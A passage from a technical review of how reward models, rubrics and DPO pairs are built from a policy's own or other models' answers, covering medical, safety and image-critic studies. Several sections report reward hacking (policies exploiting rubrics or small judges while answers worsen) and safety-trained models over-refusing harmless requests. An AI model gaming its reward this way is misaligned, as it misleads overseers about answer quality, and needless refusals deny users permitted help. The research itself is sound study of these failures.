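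The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model. HealthBench is a benchmark that grades medical answers against criteria approved by experts. The reward model trained on the policy's pairs gave a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304. The one trained on Gemini's pairs gave 22.4% and 0.280, and the one trained on both gave 30.7% and 0.303. Before training, the policy scored 10.8% and 0.172.

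With 1,000 test questions, the 4.4-point gap between the first two win rates is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. This calculation doesn't account for random differences between training runs.

Adding Gemini's pairs to the policy's raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these pairs taught the reward model superficial features that GPT-4.1 prefers but that don't make the answers better. That is plausible, but the combined set was also twice as large. Because GPT-4.1 both labelled the pairs and decided the win rates, extra labels of any kind might have moved the policy toward answers that GPT-4.1 prefers. The team used one model for both jobs to avoid a mismatch between labeller and judge, but this makes the win rate a poor guide to what people would prefer.

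Gemini wrote both answers in each of those pairs, so these superficial features can't simply be signs that Gemini wrote an answer. A more likely problem is that the reward model learned to tell excellent answers apart and then had to score the output of an unfinished base model, whose faults it had rarely seen. A critic trained only on ordinary work might have the opposite problem and misjudge excellent work.

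Neither team tested pairs of a stronger answer and the policy's own answer, which are the pairs the argument against references is about.

More data might also change the result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other developers have trained good reward models on other models' answers, using up to 20 million samples. Aggarwal and colleagues used a reward model of this kind, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, to train Qwen3-1.7B. On ordinary chat, it raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 37.5% to 43.0%. When Qwen3-1.7B instead judged pairs of its own answers, it reached 43.9%. On competition mathematics, the same reward model raised the average score only from 35.2 to 36.0. Reward models that give a score without written reasoning generally did poorly there, so the source of the training answers may not explain the small gain.

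### Why the best answers may matter most

Zhang and colleagues turned to stronger models because errors about the best answers do the most harm in RLHF, a claim that rests on a theorem. Rank all the answers the policy might give to a prompt by their true quality, and give each one its percentile q, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An imperfect reward model scores an answer u = f(q), where f may put answers in the wrong order but keeps the scores evenly spread from 0 to 1. Suppose that training reaches the ideal RLHF solution, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(u/β). The average quality of the trained policy's answers is then

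∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true percentile of the answers that receive score u, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The result is also the policy's win rate, the chance that its answer beats one from the starting policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies depends only on β, so different reward models can be compared at the same divergence.

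The formula gives the following win rates for three reward models. A smaller β means stronger training.

| Reward model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 81% | 95% |
| Ranks the worse half in reverse order | 79% | 95% |
| Ranks the better half in reverse order | 63% | 55% |

As training gets stronger, errors about the worse half stop mattering, while errors about the better half do more harm. With the third reward model, the win rate peaks at about 63% and falls with further training. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in their study of over-optimisation.

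The theorem is a good argument for accuracy at the top of the range, but a weaker one for using another model's answers. The percentiles rank the policy's own answers, so one in ten of its answers falls in the top tenth. Zhang and colleagues object that collecting top answers by sampling is very inefficient, but it is possible. West-of-N picked the best of 64 samples, and the true best of 64 lies at about the 98th percentile on average. A developer has to weigh the compute needed for those samples against the risk of training on answers unlike the policy's.

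The theorem also leaves out errors that a source cue would cause. It assumes that f depends only on quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. A reward model that prefers the longer of two equally good answers breaks this assumption.

Real training may also stop well short of the ideal solution. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient, the usual trial-and-error method for training language models. They proved that if a reward model is wrong only about answers that the policy rarely gives at the start, then the policy ends up close to where a perfect reward model would have taken it. To keep the two policies within a distance ε of each other up to training time T, the misjudged answers must start with a total probability of at most

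2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

where Δ is the reward model's largest error and B is a limit on the size of the numbers that represent an answer. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially as training continues, so the guarantee soon becomes useless in long runs. The two theorems are therefore compatible. Errors about rare, excellent answers do little harm in a short run and may do a great deal in a long one. Shang and colleagues proved their result for a simplified policy with a single prompt, so it doesn't tell developers how long is too long.

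They also proved that some errors help. If the policy often gives a mediocre answer and seldom gives an excellent one, an accurate reward can leave it stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that underrates the mediocre answer helps the policy avoid this. Ordinary accuracy penalizes such errors, so Shang and colleagues designed versions that account for how harmful each error is. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

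### Rubrics written from excellent answers

Zhang and colleagues turned strong models' answers into rubrics to learn from them without training a reward model on them. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 3. An answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

GPT-4.1 writes a first draft of the rubric from the prompt alone, then reads two strong answers and revises the criteria to distinguish between them. In the longer version, the team scores a pool of strong answers with the current rubric and gives GPT-4.1 the top two. Repeating this focuses the rubric on finer and finer differences among the best answers. During training, a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checks the policy's answers against the finished rubric.

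One prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a large vein behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric. GPT-4.1 then added several criteria, including one for recommending an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer had mentioned a scan, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

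The scan criterion applies equally well to an answer from any model. Gemini's phrasing and layout don't affect the score unless a criterion refers to them, so a rubric can use off-policy answers without picking up their source cues. However, GPT-4.1 can still write a strong model's habits into the criteria. For example, one rubric rewards a clear separation between the diagnosis, the reasoning and any disclaimers, which is partly about layout.

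The table gives the results for all the reward models and rubrics. Zhang and colleagues tested the reward models only on health questions.

| Source of the reward | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | General win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Reward model, policy's pairs | 26.8% | 0.304 | | |
| Reward model, Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs | 22.4% | 0.280 | | |
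| Reward model, both kinds of pair | 30.7% | 0.303 | | |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 31.3% |
| Rubric, one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 33.5% |
| Rubric, one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 36.8% |
| Rubric, four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 38.7% |
| Rubric, four pairs from a pool of 16 models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 39.7% |

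Better and more varied answers produced better rubrics in all three subjects. In longer runs on health and finance questions, the policy peaked early and then declined rapidly when trained with the simpler rubrics, but kept improving for much longer with the rubrics refined using varied answers.

The fairest comparison is between the reward model and the rubric that each used one Gemini 2.5 Pro pair per question. Replacing the policy's pairs with Gemini's made the reward model worse on both win rate and HealthBench score. But adding a Gemini pair to the prompt-only rubric raised the win rate by 4.8 points and the HealthBench score by 0.016.

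This doesn't show that rubrics work because they ignore style. A rubric also applies GPT-4.1's medical knowledge to every training question, whereas the 8-billion-parameter reward model has to generalise from thousands of one-word verdicts. The team also didn't write rubrics from the policy's own pairs, which would have shown how much the quality of the answers matters. The closest substitute is the rubric based on Flash-Lite, a weaker Gemini model, which barely improved on the prompt alone for health questions.

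Zhang and colleagues also checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's choice between two answers. For answers from the untrained policy, refining the rubric with four Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs raised agreement from 66.2% to 68.9%. For answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B, it rose from 40.3% to 49.2%. The improvement was therefore mostly on the stronger model's answers, where it matters according to the theorem. The team counted ties as errors, so a figure below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but it means that even refined rubrics often fail to separate two good answers.

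A policy can exploit a rubric as well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that met more of the rubric's criteria but lost to the original policy when strong models compared the answers without a rubric. Their answers fell short on qualities that the rubrics left out, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. Checking the criteria more carefully reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

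Several later systems therefore update the rubric as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares answers during training and turns their differences into new criteria, which improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses changing rubrics to train a model that writes research reports, because fixed ones don't adapt when the policy finds new evidence or tries new behaviour. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the policy together. Rubrics began as a way to use off-policy answers, but their developers have since run into the same problem that led Meta to collect new comparisons every week.

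### Benchmark scores and the critic's starting model

Developers who can't train a critic for each policy usually choose a published one by its benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the critic has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The answers come mainly from 20 models, so the benchmark tests general ability rather than accuracy on one policy's output.

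The benchmark scores predicted performance in best-of-N selection well. The team had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Across tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, the quality of the chosen answers correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.87. The team used a fairly weak generator because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

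The results were different in reinforcement learning. The team used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The table shows five of them, all trained with the same settings. "Tulu" and "Skywork" are two collections of comparisons.

| Reward model built on | Comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
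| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had higher benchmark scores and chose better answers from the 16, but the policies trained with them ended up 3 to 6 points lower. Both reward models in each matched pair learned from the same comparisons, so the difference must come from the network each one started from, not from whose answers it learned from. Even a small difference between starting networks was enough, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

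When the reward model came from the same family as the policy and was trained on the Tulu comparisons, its benchmark score hardly affected the policy's final score above a certain level. Nine such reward models scored between 50 and 69 on RewardBench 2, and all their policies finished between 59.5 and 60.7. Very bad reward models still lowered the policy's score. One trained on reversed labels scored 6.1 on the benchmark, and its policy finished at 38.0.

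Malik and colleagues also found a bias that may explain why ancestry matters, though they didn't test this explanation. Reward models tend to rank answers from the model they are built on slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever comparisons they trained on. The critic has this source cue from the start, and comparisons between two answers from one model do little to correct it. The bias should make little difference when all 16 candidates come from the same model, but in reinforcement learning the policy can drift towards the style that the critic favours.

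The last row of the table is harder to interpret. The reward models trained only on Skywork's comparisons led to policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5, below the policies from reward models trained with the Tulu comparisons. The team attributes this to a mismatch in prompts, because the policy was trained on Tulu's prompts. But the Tulu comparisons also include answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, so leaving out those comparisons removed the policy's own answers too.

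These reinforcement-learning results all come from a single policy, and the team used only reward models with the same tokenizer. A reward model can still improve a policy built on a different base model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, reward models built on Llama were used to train a Qwen policy, and the best one nearly tripled its win rate.

Even when judges write out their reasoning, higher benchmark accuracy doesn't always make them more useful for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that the most accurate version of a 4-billion-parameter judge wasn't the best one for training a policy. With a trained judge that reasons before its verdict, the policy's quality rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained judge, it was 542 at that step, so a comparison at step 460 alone would favor the untrained judge.

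In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with 1.7-billion-parameter judges earned very high scores from those judges, while a much larger judge rated them lower and lower. The decline was less severe when the small judge reasoned before scoring. The larger judge was also an AI, so the experiment shows only that the two judges came to disagree. People might not have agreed with the larger one.

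Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's family, instead of using the published reward model directly. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) tries a method that uses fewer resources. It starts with a published reward model built on Llama and updates it during reinforcement learning, using the answers of the Qwen policy being trained and the scores the reward model gives them.

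## Safety training: answers from one model or from several

In a 2025 experiment on safety training, six language models became safest after training on pairs of their own answers. They gave harmful answers nearly four times as often when a stronger model's answer was automatically preferred to their own in every training pair. The result supports the argument against using references, but most of the increase seems to come from fixing the winners in advance instead of judging each pair. Because the experiment used DPO, it is weaker evidence of how well a separate critic would rank answers.

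### Seven ways to build the pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama, two Mistral and two Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on example answers, half of them from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set. Then they trained it with DPO on pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts from the same data set, building the pairs in seven ways. To measure safety, they gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share that scored 5, the most harmful.

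| Winner | Loser | What decided the winner | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | Model's own answer | Reward model | 16% | 14% |
| Answer from a pool of 11 models | Answer from the same pool | Reward model | 30% | 22% |
| Answer in the data set | Answer in the data set | Human labels | 27% | 26% |
| Answer from a pool of six similar-sized models | Answer from the same pool | Reward model | 26% | 28% |
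| GPT-4o's answer | Model's own answer | Fixed in advance | 56% | 54% |
| A larger open model's answer | Model's own answer | Fixed in advance | 50% | 55% |
| Human-chosen answer in the data set | Model's own answer | Fixed in advance | 64% | 57% |

The human-chosen answers are the ones people preferred among those written by models derived from Alpaca, an early open chat model. Stronger models and human selection therefore replace reference data here.

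The models' own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models, and a repeat with prompts from another safety data set showed the same pattern. Their lead over the 11-model pool is less certain, because for three of the models it was only 2 or 3 answers out of 100. A cruder measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, gives the pool the lower rate, 36% against 54%. GPT-4o's judgements are probably more reliable, since a model can decline to help without using a stock phrase. The full results don't include the models before DPO, so it isn't clear whether the worst pairs made them less safe or only failed to make them safer.

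Wang and colleagues describe the problem as specific to safety, because the choice of pairs hardly affected average scores on five general benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 with every method. But these scores come from separate copies of the models, trained on general prompts, and the averages hide some larger differences on individual benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of knowledge, Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 0.37 with GPT-4o's answers as winners and 0.47 with the original labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, it scored 0.50 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.39 with the original labels.

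### Signs of a shortcut

When the winning answers came from GPT-4o, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there, whereas it fell slowly when they came from the models being trained. With a loss near zero, a model has almost nothing more to learn from the pairs, yet the models trained on GPT-4o's answers still gave harmful answers to more than half of the test requests on average.

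Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, to tell winners from losers. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the models' own almost perfectly, but its scores for self-generated winners and losers overlapped. Across the six models and the data sets, harmful answers were least common when the classifier could tell winners from losers moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can tell winners from losers by style alone when they are very easy to separate, and that pairs that barely differ carry too little information about safety. The Bradley-Terry formula also implies that a moderate gap is best, though for a different reason.

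A refusal and a harmful answer use very different words, so ideal safety pairs would also be easy to separate. Separability therefore doesn't show what the classifier relied on. The pairs with GPT-4o's answers also had their winners fixed in advance, so the pattern can't show that separability itself caused the harm.

To find the shortcut, Wang and colleagues removed three possible cues, one at a time, from the pairs that compared human-chosen answers with a model's own. The rate of harmful answers was 51% before any change, 49% after they matched the average lengths of winners and losers, 60% after they deleted stray role labels and list markers, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose two answers were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so any of these differences could be due to chance.

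Removing one cue to an answer's source leaves many others. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) applies stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model's writing was closest to that of another model from the same company, whatever the subject. If the models in *More is Less* differ as much in style, a network could still identify the source of answers with the same length or formatting. The three controls make some simple explanations less likely, but they don't rule out a source cue.

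### Judged pairs and automatic winners

The self-generated pairs also benefited from a reward model, which picked the best and worst of several answers and so passed on what it had learned about safety. In the other pairs, the winner was set automatically, so even when a model had already refused a harmful request, its refusal became the loser. Such a pair taught the model nothing about safety, or even taught it the wrong thing.

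The two pools partly control for this, since their winners were picked by the same kind of ranking. They averaged 25%, against 55% for the three sets with automatic winners and 14% for the self-generated pairs. So about three-quarters of the gap disappeared even though the pools' answers came from many models. However, pooling changes two things at once, because a reward model judges the answers and no single source always wins. Wang and colleagues describe versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model sets in which a reward model picked the winner. Results for those versions would have helped separate the two effects, but the full table of safety results doesn't include them.

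The original human labels allow a cleaner comparison. The human-labelled pairs and the pairs in the table's last row have the same winners, and neither set used the reward model. The sets differ only in their losers, which are answers that people rejected in the first set and the model's own answers in the second. Using the model's own answers as losers raised the average rate of harmful answers from 26% to 57%, and the rate rose by at least 27 points for every model. Unfamiliar winners can't explain this on their own, because both sets had them. In the second set, nobody had compared the two answers, and the winner and loser always came from different sources.

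Some of the human-chosen answers may also have been unsafe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, describe SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that reverses a pair if the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. An unsafe winner can do a lot of damage when the loser is a refusal, though it may do little when the loser is worse.

### How DPO handles unfamiliar winners

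DPO's loss depends only on how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write the winner. An ordinary critic doesn't have this weakness. Suppose training lowers the winner's log-probability by 10 and the loser's by 50. With β at 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used, the score difference is 4 and the loss is only 0.02, even though the model has become 22,000 times less likely to write the winner. The lost probability goes to other answers that may be no safer.

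Cherednichenko and Klypa observed this kind of fall when they trained a model on PKU-SafeRLHF. Across eight model families, DPO made models much safer but also made them refuse harmless requests more often and write worse answers. Adding a term that keeps each answer's probability near its starting value gave similar safety without those drawbacks. Wang and colleagues didn't test for refusals of harmless requests, so some of their safest models may also have become less helpful.

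DPO can also exaggerate the differences between two sources. Pan and colleagues note that if the losers come from the starting model and β is 1, the ideal result of DPO is a copy of the winners' source. With GPT-4o's answers as winners, the model would simply imitate GPT-4o, which ought to be fairly safe. For other values of β, the log-ratio that Pukdee and colleagues derived gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^(1/β),

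where π_w is the winners' source and π_ref is the starting model. At β = 0.1, an answer twice as likely to come from GPT-4o as from the starting model has its weight multiplied by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Real training stops well short of this, but the tendency can be dramatic. In a small experiment, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs whose winners had three bold headings and whose losers had two. The model had used about 6 headings per answer before training, and it used 81 afterwards.

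In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same preference model to judge pairs of a model's own answers (on-policy) and pairs of other models' answers (off-policy), so the labelling did not differ. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on a chat benchmark rose 9.5 points after training on its own answers and 3.1 after training on other models' answers. Zephyr-7B, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from other models'. After one round of training on other models' answers, though, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and 3.0 from other models'.

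Sun and colleagues conclude that models benefit first from varied answers and later from high-quality ones. The models in *More is Less* had also received only supervised fine-tuning before DPO, so by this reasoning other models' answers might have helped them more. Safety may differ from chat here, or the automatic labels may have cancelled the benefit.

### Fixed winners outside safety

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) later found that always treating one model's answers as the winners can also work poorly on general tasks. The study compared two sets of answers to the same prompts, mostly about mathematics, code and following instructions. In one set, many models wrote the answers and a language-model judge ranked them. In the other, a larger model's answer was always treated as better than a smaller model's. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained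 4.8 points on average across four benchmarks when trained on the judged answers, but lost 0.1 when trained on the larger-versus-smaller pairs.

Curci and colleagues also worked out how well a single stylistic feature predicts the winner. If the feature appears in a share p₁ of the winning model's answers and p₂ of the losing model's, a classifier that uses nothing else is right with probability

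½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|.

If the winning model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the losing model in 30%, that feature alone identifies the winner 75% of the time, and collecting more answer pairs doesn't change this. On answers to mathematics problems, a classifier that used only formatting scored a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another. When the winning answers come from several models, the models' formatting habits partly cancel out.

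Curci and colleagues then mixed answers from nine models without using a judge to compare individual pairs. A model's general benchmark performance determined whether its answers usually won. Compared with using a fixed pair of models, this raised the average score of three of the four models they trained, though the results remained well below those from judged data. Using more sources therefore helped when it kept one model from always winning, contrary to what the title *More is Less* implies. They didn't test pairs of the trained model's own answers, so their results don't challenge the finding that such pairs work best for safety.

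Choosing the preferred answer by which model wrote it, without a judge, can also work well. Geng and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tulu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models and GPT-4o's labels, gave 63.0. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the automatic labels, and replacing those labels with GPT-4o's gave 62.9.

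The outcome depended on which models wrote the pairs. When the preferred answer always came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters, the trained model got worse, and the probabilities of both answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that lowering the probability of answers much better than the model's own made it worse. It is unclear why the fixed pairs in the two studies gave such different results.

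### Other models' answers in safety training

Safe answers from other models can work well as the preferred answers in training pairs if someone checks that the rejected answers are unsafe. For *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) collected unsafe answers from four Llama and Qwen models and paired each with a preferred safe answer from one of two unrelated models. DPO on these pairs reduced the rate of harmful answers by 10% to 30% on topics and attack styles missing from the training data. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs.

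An answer's source perfectly predicted whether it won, as in the worst sets in *More is Less*, but here every winner was safe and every loser was unsafe. This suggests that checking the pairs matters more than drawing both answers from one model. The study didn't include self-generated winners, which might have done even better. One of the four models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, began to refuse more than 20% of harmless requests, so it may have partly learned to refuse anything that looked risky.

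Supervised fine-tuning can isolate the effect of unfamiliar text, because it has no rejected answers and so can't reward a model for telling two sources apart. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) asked reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, then trained them on their answers after a safety classifier had removed the unsafe ones. For six of the seven models, this gave a better overall safety score than all five other training methods tested, some of which used a stronger model's answers.

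Lee and colleagues also had two models of similar size exchange training data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's average failure rate on safety tests, which counted refusals of harmless requests, fell by 14.3 points when it trained on Qwen's answers and by only 8.0 points when it trained on its own. But the Qwen model's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after it trained on DeepSeek's answers. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that when its teacher model's training data lacked self-generated answers, safety stayed about level while nearly all general scores fell.

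A model's own answers also become off-policy as training changes the model. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore drew fresh answers throughout training. A frozen copy of the model, with added safety instructions, gave feedback on every token. Across five models, this gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on a fixed set of the model's own answers, with the largest gains on the smaller models. The method also changed the kind of feedback, so the fresh answers may not account for all of the improvement.

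## Images: what happens when real photographs are added

Adding photographs to a critic's training data doesn't seem to have made it worse at judging generated images. HPSv3, an image critic from August 2025, learned from a mixture that included nearly 58,000 photographs. On pairs of generated images, it did slightly better than the same network trained only on such pairs. But the mixture differed in several other ways, and HPSv3's developers report no version that left out only the photographs, so the photographs' effect is unknown.

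### Critics from 2023

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a critic for text-to-image generators, using prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of generated pictures. Annotators ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. The critic, also called ImageReward, agreed with the annotators' choices 65.1% of the time. Annotators agreed with one another only 65.3% of the time, so many of these pairs must have been close in quality.

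*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who wanted the pictures for themselves. In its web app, a user typed a prompt, saw two generated images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the loser with a new image. PickScore, a critic trained on 583,747 of these choices, scored 70.5% at predicting new choices, while human experts judging other people's prompts scored 68.0%. Random guessing scored 56.8% because the scoring rule gave partial credit for ties.

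"Pick-a-Pic" argues against testing generators on captions of photographs, because people mainly want fictional images that no camera could capture. No reference photograph exists for such prompts. Even on photograph captions, FID, which measures likeness to real photographs, was a poor guide to quality. It ranked nine generators in almost the reverse of people's order, with a correlation of −0.90, while PickScore's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with people's.

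*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a critic, HPSv2, trained on HPDv2, a data set of 798,090 human choices between images, some of them photographs. Some prompts were captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and for those the original photograph was one of the options. About 28,000 of the 107,515 training groups, each with four images, came from COCO. If each of those 28,000 groups had one photograph, about 13% of the training pairs compare a photograph with a generated image.

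Ten people judged each pair in the test set, so Wu and colleagues could measure how often two annotators agreed. The table compares photographs with images from DALL-E 2, one of the best generators at the time.

| Other image came from | Agreement when compared with a photograph | Agreement when compared with a DALL-E 2 image |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| CogView2 | 68.1% | 65.7% |
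| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| VQ-Diffusion | 84.4% | 80.8% |
| VQGAN+CLIP | 88.2% | 82.5% |
| GLIDE | 90.2% | 91.5% |

Comparisons involving a photograph were about as easy to judge as those involving an image from another good generator. Both kinds of image gave clear results against GLIDE and close results against Stable Diffusion 2.0. Annotators agreed 67.3% of the time when comparing a photograph with a DALL-E 2 image. If all such pairs were alike, each annotator would pick the more popular image about 79% of the time, compared with about 95% for photographs against GLIDE. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, pairs are most informative when this figure is about 92%, so human-judged pairs with photographs were not generally too easy to be useful for training, even in 2023.

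### Photographs as an upper bound

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) thought HPDv2's photographs were too poor and its generators too old, so in *HPSv3* they built a larger data set, HPDv3, with better photographs to mark the upper end of quality. They gathered about 5 million images from the internet and scored their attractiveness with a small model trained on 20,000 annotated images. They kept the top tenth from each of 12 categories, such as food or architecture, which left 57,759 images.

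A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, then wrote a caption for each photograph. Several generators made new images from the captions, matching each original photograph's aspect ratio so that shape alone wouldn't reveal which image was real.

Between 9 and 19 people chose the winner of each pair, so a photograph could lose. To qualify, an annotator had to match professional artists' judgments on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The finished data set has 1.17 million comparisons of 1.08 million images, only about 5% of which are photographs.

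HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It gives each image an average score μ and a spread s instead of a single number. The predicted chance that image a beats image b is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability averaged over both spreads:

P(a beats b) = average of σ(r_a − r_b), where r_a ~ N(μ_a, s_a²) and r_b ~ N(μ_b, s_b²).

A lead of 2 points with no spread gives an 88% chance of winning. If the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 78%. The critic can therefore become less confident about pairs with unreliable labels without changing its average scores. Modeling the spread raised accuracy on HPDv3's test pairs only from 76.3% to 76.9%.

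### Separating the network from the data

On those test pairs, PickScore was right 65.6% of the time, HPSv2 65.3% and ImageReward 58.6%. Ma and colleagues also trained the HPSv3 design on older data sets and tried smaller networks on the new data. These runs make it less clear how much of HPSv3's lead of more than 11 points comes from adding photographs. The table gives accuracy on four test sets. CLIP and BLIP are older networks that match images to captions.

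| Network | Training data | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (the original ImageReward) | ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| CLIP (PickScore) | Pick-a-Pic | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| CLIP (HPSv2) | HPDv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| CLIP | New mixture | 62.4% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | New mixture | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
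| Qwen2-VL-7B | ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | HPDv2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (HPSv3) | New mixture | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

A large gain required both the new data and the larger network. The 7-billion-parameter network reached 76.9% on HPDv3 when trained on the new mixture, but only 66.6% when trained on HPDv2. CLIP trained on the new mixture reached 63.5%, slightly below HPSv2. Perhaps only a large network can make use of the new data, but the team also trained every network with the same settings, which may have suited the largest one best.

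The new mixture differs from the older data sets in much more than its photographs. It contains 652,000 new pairs of photographs and images from recent generators, 250,000 pairs selected from HPDv2, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward, and 150,000 choices by users of Midjourney, a commercial generator. The new pairs come from the same collection as HPDv3's test set, which gives HPSv3 an advantage on that test. To isolate the effect of the photographs, the team would have had to replace the pairs that include them with an equal number of pairs of generated images and train the same network again.

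Two of the tests in the table, ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic, are still relevant to the argument against references because they contain only generated images. If adding photographs had made the critic worse at distinguishing similar generated images, HPSv3 should have scored lower on these tests than the same network trained on each data set alone. It scored 1.3 points higher on ImageReward and 2.2 points higher on Pick-a-Pic. The Pick-a-Pic lead could easily be chance, since that test set has only 500 pairs. Photographs were also a small part of the training mixture, so these results are only a weak test of their effect.

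The team also used the critics to rank 11 image generators. HPSv3's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with people's, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.81 for PickScore. The two older critics got about a third of HPDv3's pairs wrong, but many of those errors cancelled out in the averages.

### What the agreement figures mean

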